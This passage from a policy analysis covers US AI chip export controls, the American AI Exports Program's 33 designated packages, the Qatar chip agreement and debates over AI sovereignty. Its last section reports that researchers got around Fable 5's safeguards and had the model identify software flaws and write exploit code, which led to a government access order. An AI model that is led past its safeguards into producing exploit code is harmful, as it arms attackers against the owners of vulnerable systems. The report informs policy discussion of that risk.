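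The framework would still have left smugglers a smaller loophole. A buyer could have obtained 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, so 30 shell companies could have obtained 51,000 in one year, more than a country's three-year cap. BIS would have counted companies with the same ultimate owner as one buyer, but smugglers use shell companies to hide the owner. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested lowering the exemption to about 300 H100s, so that smugglers would need 170 companies to obtain the same number.

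The caps also gave Washington something to trade. A government that wanted more chips could offer assurances in return for a doubled cap, or negotiate an arrangement that let its companies apply for authorisation. The United States has less to offer a country whose companies can already buy as many chips as they like. But the framework didn't mention any way for a country to move up into the group of allies, so the governments that cared most about their status had less incentive to make such offers.

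India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group, and BIS had divided the European Union by including Germany and Spain but not Poland and Portugal. Exclusion probably offended most of the excluded countries more than it restricted them, because few data centres hold close to 50,000 H100s. India was an exception. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected it to reach its cap quickly and wanted BIS to raise the cap.

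Critics also feared that the framework would drive customers to China. A country that expects to reach its cap, or worries that a future president will lower it, has a reason to start building on Chinese technology early. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese companies can supply enough good chips. If they can't, even an offended government will still buy American chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called foreign competition in cloud services, above all from China, "latent but real", but they raised it mainly as an objection to a much stricter policy that would have restricted close allies too.

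No one can test these arguments against experience because BIS never enforced the framework. The business case against it was simpler. The software company Oracle wanted to "flood the zone" with American products, and any licence requirement slows that down.

### Eighteen months from announcement to repeal

The dates matter because the framework stayed in the regulations long after the government had given it up.

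| Date | Export controls | Export promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The framework takes effect, but companies have until 15 May to comply | |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the rescission and tells its officials not to enforce the framework | |
| 23 July 2025 | | Trump signs the order creating the export programme |
| 20 February 2026 | | Kratsios announces the package in New Delhi |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases its new rule | Commerce announces the first 33 designated packages |
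| 19 November 2026 | BIS publishes the rule, which takes effect and removes the framework | |

An agency can repeal a regulation only by publishing another rule that changes the text. In May 2025 BIS promised to repeal the AI diffusion framework and issue a replacement later, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden* (2025). It did neither for 18 months. During that time the regulations required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Poland or Brazil, and companies that shipped without one were relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement.

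Most exporters could accept that, but it left some useful provisions in doubt. The framework had extended US controls to foreign-made chips bound for any country, if their makers used certain American technology or equipment. Without this provision, a rule on exports to Indonesia might not cover an Nvidia chip shipped there directly from a Taiwanese factory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that companies had been unsure which parts of the framework still applied.

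BIS dismantled the AI diffusion framework in November 2026 but kept two parts of it in force. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several of the exceptions to it and the controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and an exception that lets companies send chips abroad for manufacturing steps.

### What applied in the meantime

The United States still controlled chip exports after dropping the framework, under restrictions it had begun imposing in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those restrictions a year later to make it harder for China to modernise its military. From May 2025 to November 2026, companies needed licences to send advanced AI chips to arms-embargoed countries, to companies headquartered in them, and to another group of countries that included Saudi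 Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In practice, they needed no licence for most other buyers.

The next table compares the three periods for data-centre chips. It assumes that none of the first four buyers has Chinese owners or rents computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Framework as written | May 2025 to November 2026, in practice | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cloud company in Germany | No licence | No licence | No licence |
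| Polish cloud company in Poland | Licence above 1,700 H100s a year, up to the country's cap | No licence | No licence |
| Indonesian cloud company in Indonesia | Same as Poland | No licence | Licence |
| Saudi cloud company in Saudi Arabia | Same as Poland | Licence | Licence |
| Chinese company, at home or abroad | Licence, normally refused | Licence | Licence, which can also apply to chips it rents abroad |

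The administration also loosened its policy towards China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau and began to judge each application on its merits (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions set out in the Federal Register include a requirement that a company ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it sells to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer also has to screen its own customers so that barred organisations can't use the chips remotely.

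Another restriction, now suspended, would extend the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, making it harder for such companies to buy through subsidiaries. BIS introduced it in September 2025 and suspended it that November, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

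The largest gap concerned rented chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't get a licence to buy 5,000 chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre.

### Licences for data centres with Chinese customers

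The Bureau of Industry and Security acted on this gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre, whatever country it is in, if the company knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to a customer headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the arms-embargoed countries), or to one whose ultimate parent is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described this control as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but it depends on where the data centre's customer or that customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

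"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the threshold also covers much smaller projects. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a Chinese company could not stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten networked sites. Without such a network, it would be hard to train one large model across the ten sites.

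The control also applies after the sale. If a Thai data centre starts with only local customers and a year later rents 2,000 of its chips to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

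BIS will decide these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but a data centre operator may find it hard to tell what a customer is running on rented chips.

The framework's limits on remote use barred authorised operators from training the most advanced closed models for companies from outside the allied group, but let customers everywhere use finished models. The training ban would have affected an Indian start-up as well as a Chinese one. The November rule does not restrict the Indian start-up, but it covers almost any use by Chinese companies, including running a finished model.

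### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

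Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned about this country-by-country approach in May 2025, predicting that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil's place on the list shows that BIS is already worried about Latin America, although it doesn't prove that smugglers have moved there. BIS has tried to discourage further shifts by threatening import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

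A third change tightens the rules for chip factories. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory that makes advanced chips for a designer BIS has not approved must generally presume that they are controlled AI chips. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a place where AI chips require a licence. Otherwise a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it under a harmless description.

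Johnson connected the timing of the rule with reports about Megaspeed, a company that had agreed $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The reports may have sped up the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could hardly have written 132 pages in response to a few days of news. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Part of the pressure for tighter controls therefore came from outside Commerce, the department that runs the export programme.

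The rule could still change. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and lets the public comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

### Two data centres in Indonesia

Suppose two companies each want to install 10,000 H100s near Jakarta. One is Indonesian and the other is a large American cloud company.

Under the framework, the Indonesian company's order would have used 158 million TPP, a fifth of Indonesia's cap. The company could have bought the first 1,700 chips without a licence, and BIS would normally have approved the rest unless other buyers had used up the cap. The American company, once authorised, could have gone ahead without a licence as long as it kept no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in Indonesia. To place 10,000 chips there, it would have needed about 143,000 in total.

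Between May 2025 and November 2026, neither company needed a licence in practice. Now it depends on who owns the chips and who rents them:

| Customers | Indonesian-owned data centre | US-owned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian hospitals | Licence, because of the country | No licence, but reports to BIS |
| A Chinese company training a model on 500 chips | Licence, because of the country | No licence, but reports to BIS |
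| A Chinese company training a model on 2,000 chips | Licence, because of both the country and the customer | Licence, because of the customer |
| A Chinese online shop using 2,000 chips to recommend products | Licence, because of the country | No licence, but reports to BIS |

The Indonesian company may be honest and serve only hospitals, yet it needs a licence that its American competitor doesn't. BIS has a reasonable argument for the difference, because it can question, inspect and punish an American company much more easily than an Indonesian one, and the reports should help it keep track of the chips. But American ownership doesn't prevent theft or stop a customer from lying about its parent company. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five countries, because they can promise a delivery date without waiting for a licence.

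The same difference affects export packages. If a designated consortium sells the Indonesian health ministry a data centre, the chips need a licence. If an American member of the consortium owns the data centre and rents computing power to the ministry, the chips don't need one, as long as the exporter files its reports. A consortium that wants to finish quickly will prefer to rent out computing power. The ministry would get its X-ray software sooner but would own less of the system it depends on.

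### What nobody has replaced

Nothing has replaced several of the framework's functions. BIS no longer limits how many chips a country can buy in total. American cloud companies can put any share of their computing power abroad, provided they get the necessary licences. Neither the November rule nor the export package keeps the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, which was one of the framework's main purposes. If the package works, it will move more computing power abroad.

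Nothing has replaced the special control on model weights either. A consortium could now install a closed American model in the Indian health ministry's own data centre without the licence the framework would have required. Developers may still refuse to hand over the weights, their most valuable asset, but that is now mainly their own decision.

Washington's bargaining position has changed too. Under the framework, it offered governments more chips in return for assurances. It now offers them promotion and perhaps loans through the export programme, and threatens them with penalties under the November rule if they tolerate smuggling. A government with no smuggling problem and no need for a loan has less reason to negotiate than it would have had under a cap.

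The administration always planned to both promote and control AI exports. *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Action Plan put building alliances and using export controls in the same pillar. But the order that created the programme did not specify which controls the packages would have to comply with, and for more than a year the rules that applied were mostly those from 2022 and 2023.

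### Where promotion and control meet

Export promotion and export control now overlap in licensing, where designated packages get priority review. Before 19 November, that review made no difference in Indonesia or Brazil, because chips going there needed no licence in practice. It could now save a consortium weeks or months in five more markets. BIS released the rule on the same day that Commerce announced its first 33 designations.

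Designation and licensing are separate reviews. Commerce may designate a package before it has a customer, but when the consortium applies for a licence, BIS can look at an actual sale: who will own the data centre, who will rent computing power in it, and how likely the chips are to be diverted. A designated package can therefore still be refused a licence. This is appropriate because a good offer to Indonesian hospitals can become a bad one if the data centre's main tenant turns out to be Chinese.

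One risk is that designation makes the second review less strict. BIS belongs to the department whose secretary has already declared the package to be in the national interest, and American diplomats may have spent months recommending it to the buyer. An official who then wanted to refuse the licence would be under pressure to justify the decision. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it could hardly have happened yet, less than three weeks after the first designations. BIS could make it easier to check by publishing its approval rates for designated consortia and for other applicants.

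Staffing is a more immediate problem. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted in 2025 that the government had enough people to handle thousands of licensing decisions and dozens of negotiations. BIS has since taken on five more countries and a new kind of application from data centres, some with a deadline in February. If it has no more staff than before, giving priority to 33 packages will make other applicants wait longer. These could include the Indonesian company buying 10,000 chips, even if its American supplier never joined a consortium.

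## What has the programme delivered by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the programme had produced a list of 33 packages that American officials can offer to foreign buyers. No company or government appears to have announced a sale made through it. In November the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips, but it seems to have done so outside the programme.

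### From 78 applications to 33 packages

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June. David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times" what officials had estimated, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He said the applicants included small and medium-sized businesses as well as major AI companies.

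The response shows that American suppliers want the government's backing. It is much weaker evidence of foreign demand, because applicants didn't need a buyer and could apply more than once.

Commerce designated 33 packages on 16 November, or 42 per cent of the applications. Some of the other 45 may still be under review. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), published on 6 July, promised a full review of every application, and Stan described the 33 as the first group. Until Commerce accounts for the rest, the 42 per cent is weak evidence of how strict the review is.

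| Step | Date | Days since Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Trump signs the export order | 23 July 2025 | 0 |
| Commerce announces the programme | 21 October 2025 | 90 |
| Applications for pre-set packages open | 1 April 2026 | 252 |
| Applications close | 30 June 2026 | 342 |
| Commerce designates 33 packages | 16 November 2026 | 481 |
| Applications for on-demand deals open | 30 November 2026 | 495 |

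The designations came eight weeks after 20 September, roughly the last date that Commerce's timetable allowed. Early applicants waited longer. A complete proposal filed on 1 April should have had an answer by about 20 June, before the round closed, but the designations came almost five months after that date.

Commerce may have held back early decisions so it could announce the first group together, which would have kept the fastest applicants from getting a head start with foreign buyers. However, the notice describes a separate timeline for each proposal. The July statement gave no date for the decisions.

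The volume of applications is a fair excuse for part of the delay. If Commerce had enough reviewers to handle the expected 26 applications in the 81 days between 30 June and 19 September, 78 applications would have taken 243 days at the same pace, until the end of February 2027. This is a rough estimate, because some applications arrived before June and Commerce may not have finished all 78. Still, Commerce did not do badly, given that it received three times the expected applications and took less than twice the planned time.

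### Delays, confusion and staff

The longest wait was before applications opened. Commerce announced the programme on the last day the order allowed and opened applications 162 days later. Industry's request for more time to comment explains only about two weeks of that gap. When Commerce set the opening date in March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".

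Axios did not give examples, but its own article probably contains one. It said Commerce was calling for both complete and on-demand packages, although companies couldn't apply for on-demand deals until 30 November. A software company that read the March announcement the same way could have spent weeks preparing a proposal that Commerce wasn't ready to accept.

The July hearing raised more lasting concerns, reported by IANS, about whether the Commerce and State departments had enough staff and clear enough responsibilities for their growing work in commercial diplomacy. The article's summary attributes the staffing warning to officials, but the article itself doesn't identify who gave it. The confusion over responsibilities is understandable, because Trump's order has Commerce run the programme while the Secretary of State coordinates the wider effort.

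The Foreign Commercial Service, Commerce's network of trade officers abroad, leads the programme's work overseas. It has about 200 personnel and a presence at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Fogel said its offices still covered about 95 per cent of the world's gross domestic product. IANS didn't report any plan to hire more people.

Fogel's figure is a reasonable answer for a service that mostly helps companies find large markets, but a poor one for a programme that is also supposed to help developing countries adopt AI. Sub-Saharan Africa produces only about 2 per cent of world output, so a trade service could reach 95 per cent without an office there. The Foreign Commercial Service does have some African offices, but a measure based on output would barely change whether or not it had one in Malawi.

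The service also has few staff for the markets it covers. The International Trade Administration, to which it belongs, operates in 80 markets abroad, so 200 people average two or three per market. They also have to help sellers of aircraft, medical equipment and farm machinery, and they now have 33 AI packages to explain, more than the number of *applications* officials had expected. If Commerce approves many of the remaining 45, their workload will grow.

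On-demand deals could make this work easier, because an officer would be helping with a known buyer and product. They could also make it harder, because each deal needs its own review and has its own deadline. The effect will depend largely on how many companies apply.

### Who leads the packages?

Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reported that several of the 19 companies behind the 33 packages lead more than one. Leadership is therefore fairly concentrated. If three companies lead more than one package, the other 16 lead one each, which leaves those three with 17 of the 33, more than half. If five do, they lead 19.

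The leaders come from different parts of the AI industry. Microsoft runs one of the largest cloud services, and IBM sells computers and software. Snowflake stores and organises companies' data, Palo Alto Networks sells cybersecurity, and Salesforce sells business applications. Armada makes small data centres for remote places. Armada (2026) announced on 16 November that Commerce had named it a "priority team leader", the role that Commerce's rules call "anchor member".

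This variety is useful because a package will probably be strongest in the layer its leader sells. A hospital network worried about stolen records might start with Palo Alto Networks, while a mining company far from any city might prefer Armada. All the consortia had to cover the other layers too, but a buyer would be wise to ask whether the partners providing them are as good as the leader.

The packages are likely to differ less in their chips. Nvidia supplies most of the world's advanced AI chips, AMD is its main American rival, and Commerce lets one company supply any number of consortia. The choice of leading closed models is also narrow, and the most obvious suppliers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two packages with different leaders could therefore depend on the same chipmaker and the same model developer. If Nvidia were short of chips, a ministry that switched from one package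 to the other might not get them any sooner.

A buyer may also have far fewer than 33 packages to choose from. The American AI Exports Program website describes a menu for "global, regional, or country-specific markets", so some packages may not be for sale in a given country. A company that leads several packages may have designed one for each region, or one for hospitals and another for banks. A Kenyan health ministry, for example, might find only a few consortia willing to deliver a health system to Kenya.

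### What Salesforce is selling

Salesforce is best known for software that keeps track of a company's customers. Its package shows how loosely a company can interpret "full stack". Stan gives most of the parts:

- Hardware and cloud. The package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on American infrastructure. Salesforce does not make servers, and it built Hyperforce to run on the data centres of large cloud companies.
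- Data. Informatica, which Salesforce bought in 2025, handles data governance, meaning the rules and tools that control who can use which data and keep records accurate.
- Models. Customers can use Salesforce's own xGen models or models from other developers.
- Security. Stan doesn't name a supplier for this layer, although every consortium had to include one.
- Applications. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, lets customers set up agents that answer questions or process requests.

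Salesforce or a company it owns therefore supplies the main product in at least two layers, data and applications, and has its own products in two more. It could probably have sold much the same combination without a consortium. Commerce's rules allow such a package, and a customer may prefer to deal with one company when something breaks. But the package does little to bring together American firms that would not otherwise have worked with each other.

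Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, Missionforce, leads the bid. Salesforce says all 15 US Cabinet departments and governments in more than 30 countries use its technology, Stan reported. The company promotes agents that "modernize government services and business operations" in its announcement, which Targeted News Service carried.

A health ministry could use such agents to book appointments, remind patients to collect their tuberculosis medicine or answer questions about clinic hours. It would need a different tool to read chest X-rays, perhaps a specialised model from an outside developer. A package that covers all five layers could therefore still lack the tool the ministry wanted most.

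Salesforce also has less use than a chip seller for some of the benefits of designation. If customers reach its software over the internet and the chips stay in existing data centres, a sale may not require an export licence, in which case faster licensing would not help. Introductions to ministries could still help, especially outside the 30 or so countries where its technology already supports government work.

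### A designation is not a sale

Announcements about American AI exports tend to mix three very different events.

| Event | What has happened | What still has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Commerce has put a package on its menu | The consortium finds a buyer and arranges financing and any licences | Salesforce's package, November 2026 |
| Government agreement | Washington has agreed to allow exports up to a limit | Buyers place orders and meet the security conditions | Qatar, November 2026 |
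| Sale | A customer has chosen a supplier and agreed terms | The supplier delivers and the customer pays | Salesforce and the British tax authority, October 2026 |

The third example was Salesforce's deal with HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, announced on 15 October in *Salesforce Selected by HMRC to Modernise Tax Services for UK Citizens* (Daly, 2026). The authority will bring old systems together on one Salesforce platform and give its staff AI tools to help them answer taxpayers. The agreement runs for up to 15 years and is worth up to £2 billion, or about £133 million a year if the authority spends the full amount.

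Salesforce's agreement with the British government came a month before Commerce designated the company's package, so the designation can't have produced it. The agreement shows that Salesforce could win a major foreign government customer without the designation.

Commerce's general export figures could also be mistaken for results of the programme. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) counts deals that American companies won with the government's help between 20 January 2025 and October 2026. The total is more than five times the $73.4 billion for the same part of the Biden administration. Commerce published the total in October, before any package was designated, so none of the $383 billion can come from designated packages.

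The export totals are also hard to compare. At the July hearing, the State Department reported more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since January 2025, and Commerce reported $428 billion in deals for 2025 alone, according to IANS. Commerce's figure for one year is larger than its October figure for 21 months, possibly because the October total covers only deals won through advocacy. State and Commerce may also both count a sale that an ambassador and a trade officer worked on together.

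The AI programme could have the same problem once sales begin. If a designated company signs a contract it had been negotiating for two years, Commerce will be tempted to credit the programme. Commerce could make such claims easier to check by publishing when negotiations began, what help officials gave and which rival bids they knew about.

It is too early to call the lack of an announced sale a failure. Less than three weeks passed between the first designations and early December, and governments often take a year or more to buy a large computer system. On-demand deals may produce the first results, because companies apply for them with a specific sale in mind, but by then Commerce had been accepting those applications for less than a week.

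### The agreement with Qatar

On 23 November, a week after the designations, Commerce announced a deal with Qatar that will matter more to chipmakers in the short term. Commerce will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there.

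The deal's security requirements cover physical access to the chips and remote access to their computing power. They include "know your customer" checks, which require a data centre to find out who is really renting from it. Without these checks, a Chinese company could rent the chips through a subsidiary. BIS will monitor compliance with the requirements.

Commerce values the potential exports at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion, it is about $67,000 or more for each of the 300,000 chips. That seems high for the chips alone, so Commerce may be including servers and networking equipment, or expecting Qatar to buy newer, more expensive models by 2028. Commerce does not name the chips or the American companies that will operate the data centres.

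The figure is a maximum. Commerce has agreed to allow the exports but does not report that Qatar has promised to buy anything. QAI could order only 20,000 chips. The American companies also have to decide whether enough customers want computing power in Qatar. Commerce links the agreement to an economic partnership that Trump made with Qatar in May 2025, which it values at $1.2 trillion or more, but that total covers far more than AI, so we can infer little from it about how many chips Qatar will order.

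The agreement almost certainly isn't part of the export programme. Commerce's announcement doesn't mention the programme, a consortium or a designated package. The agreement covers chips, with no mention of data systems, models or applications. It also resembles deals that Commerce made before the programme accepted any proposals. In November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, according to Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

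QAI's limit is almost three times as high as either of those. QAI alone could now receive as many chips as Qatar's whole cap under the abandoned AI diffusion framework would have allowed in H100s, even if that cap had been doubled. Any recent model would also be considerably faster than an H100. The 200,000 chips for American-run data centres are less of a change, because the cap would not have applied to authorised American companies.

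The agreement and the programme could still overlap. Microsoft or another company that leads a package might operate one of the Qatari data centres, and a consortium might sell models and applications that run there. An American company could also ask Commerce to support a specific Qatari deal through the on-demand route. In either case, Commerce could count the same chips under both the agreement and the programme.

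Qatar also needs little of what the programme offers. It can pay for chips without an EXIM loan, and its officials can easily meet American companies. It mainly needed permission, because BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to Qatar since 2023, and it got that by negotiating directly with Washington. Buyers in a country such as Kenya, by contrast, can usually import the chips without a licence but may lack the money, the trained staff and a trade officer who has time to explain 33 packages. A first sale there would be better evidence that the programme works than another large chip deal in the Gulf.

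## Does buying the American stack leave a country in control of its AI?

A country that buys an American package controls the parts it can keep running without the seller. These can include its servers, its data and an open-weight model, but not a closed model it reaches over the internet. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Customers around the world lost access to them for more than two weeks.

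### Kratsios's argument

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that buying American technology would make a country more sovereign, not less. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The AI stack is so complex that no country can realistically build all of it alone.
2. A country that holds out for self-sufficiency will fall behind while it tries, and will probably fail.
3. "Real AI sovereignty" therefore means owning and using the best technology available for the benefit of your own people. A buyer can keep sensitive data at home and adapt American models to its own languages.
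4. The country's own companies can develop their technology in the meantime.

Most countries can't build a full AI stack of their own. Even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan for many of its best chips. A report by Brookings, an American think tank, and the Centre for European Policy Studies reached the same conclusion, according to Brookings' summary, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

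But the two think tanks draw a different lesson from this and recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, decides which dependencies it can realistically reduce, and spreads its purchases among several suppliers. It also uses standards and purchasing rules to make sure parts from different makers work together. An American model or cloud service fits easily into such a plan. A package that covers all five layers fits less well, though customers of the pre-set consortia may buy only some of the layers.

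A government can buy American chips, use a French model and pay a local company to write the application. Kratsios left out this middle course in the second step of his argument, where he contrasted rapid adoption with isolation.

The third step is the weakest, because a country can use technology without owning it. Kratsios said of the infrastructure American companies build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." That is true of a data centre that a ministry has paid for, but not of a cloud service or a closed model, which the ministry can use only as long as the supplier provides it. The fourth step depends on how far local companies can take part, and the Commerce Department lets them supply their own models only by exception.

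### What a health ministry would control

Contracts differ, but the health ministry that wants to screen chest X-rays would typically face something like this:

| Layer | What the ministry can own | What it usually rents or licenses | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Servers in its own building | Computing power and storage in the cloud | Cloud services at once; new chips and repairs for its own servers |
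| Data systems | X-rays, patient records and radiologists' notes | Software that stores and sorts them | The software, and access to records in the supplier's cloud |
| Models | A downloaded copy of an open-weight model | A closed model that it reaches over the internet | The closed model at once; the open copy keeps working |
| Security | Its encryption keys | Monitoring software and updates | Updates, so that protection gets weaker over time |
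| Applications | A program written for it, if the contract includes the code | Subscription software | The subscription |

The US government can't remotely switch off an ordinary server in the ministry's basement, but it could refuse export licences for new chips, and the supplier could stop repairing the old ones or updating their software. If the ministry replaces its chips every five years, as in the $500 million example, it will need American permission or a different supplier within five years.

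Keeping data at home doesn't necessarily put it beyond the reach of American authorities. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, they can use a warrant to make a US cloud company hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The ministry can guard against this by encrypting the records and keeping the only keys, but the X-rays have to be decrypted for a model to analyse them. Some chips can decrypt data inside a protected area that the cloud company can't access, which may be what Kratsios meant by "cryptographically protected confidentiality". The ministry would have to insist on that protection, because a data centre in its own capital doesn't provide it automatically.

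A country's control depends most on which model it chooses. With an open-weight model on its own servers, the ministry could keep reading X-rays for years after the developer stopped supporting the model or went bankrupt. An open model trained on local images may well be good enough for a narrow task like spotting tuberculosis. But the most capable general-purpose models are closed, and their developers rarely give customers a copy.

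US export rules also encourage renting in Indonesia and four other countries, because American companies can install advanced chips there without the licence that local owners need.

### The cost of changing supplier

A buyer also loses some control if it can't afford to leave. Suppose the ministry pays an American supplier $6 million a year for the model and the application, and a Korean company offers an equally good system for $5 million. The figures are invented. Switching would cost the ministry $6 million once:

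- $1 million to connect the new system to patient records;
- $2 million to test the new model on local X-rays;
- $3 million to retrain doctors and nurses.

Over five years, staying costs the ministry $30 million and leaving costs $31 million, so it stays with the more expensive system. The American supplier could raise its price to almost $6.2 million a year and staying would still cost less.

If the ministry had insisted at the start on standard data formats and an application that works with any model, it could keep the application and replace only the model. If the same saving of $1 million a year were available and testing the model were the only expense of switching, leaving would cost $27 million over the five years, $3 million less than staying. The technology is equally American in both cases, so the difference in cost comes from what the ministry asked for before it signed.

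Kratsios addressed this worry by saying that the United States wanted to lead an AI ecosystem without "vendor-lock-in", and that American companies would win on the merits in open competition. He probably meant it, since a buyer who fears being trapped may not buy.

But the companies write the contracts, and each of them earns more from a customer who can't easily leave. The Commerce Department could counter this when it reviews packages, but ease of changing supplier is not among the four things it considers before designating one. NIST's work on open protocols for AI agents might eventually make switching easier, though it has not yet produced a standard. For now, a buyer has to negotiate its own exit terms.

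### What France and India meant by sovereignty

IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes three ways governments at the summit used the word "sovereignty." India meant building its own capability from the ground up, France meant not depending on a few powerful technology companies, and the United States meant that countries would adopt the American stack under local control.

French President Emmanuel Macron praised India for making a "deliberate sovereign choice" to develop small, task-specific language models that run on smartphones. He said India and Europe "chose independence, and both were right". He also presented European investment in large language models as a counterweight to foreign companies.

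Macron's case is strongest for jobs that a small model can do. A model that runs on a nurse's phone keeps working when the connection fails or a foreign government changes its policy. But this makes the country independent in only one or two layers of the stack, because the phone and its chip probably come from abroad. A small model also can't replace the most capable closed models in demanding work such as finding flaws in a hospital's software.

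India's government launched several domestic models at the summit. According to IAPS, the government also announced more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced-technology start-ups. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that data "belongs to those who generate it".

Brookings sees India's strategy as more modest than IAPS does. It says India wants to use its existing digital systems to improve public services, and to make AI work across 22 languages, rather than create an entirely independent stack. The two readings differ mainly in emphasis. India can build its own models and applications while buying chips from Nvidia, which is roughly what Brookings recommends to other countries.

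The think tanks also interpreted Kratsios's speech differently. Brookings welcomed his talk of partnership and strategic autonomy as a sign that the United States was willing to adapt its offer to local needs. IAPS concluded that, in practice, his version of sovereignty still meant adopting American chips, models and infrastructure instead of building alternatives. Both interpretations are fair, because Kratsios had changed how he described the offer, but two months later Commerce published rules requiring an American company to lead every package.

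An analysis by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that most of the leaders in New Delhi are unlikely to achieve much AI sovereignty, because decades of American technological dominance have shaped the systems their countries already use. It says they need assured access to AI while managing the risks of depending on foreigners. That assurance failed in June.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

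Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for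 everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

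The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In that account, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. That charge is much more serious than the one Anthropic described. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its version is easier to check because it named the models it compared.

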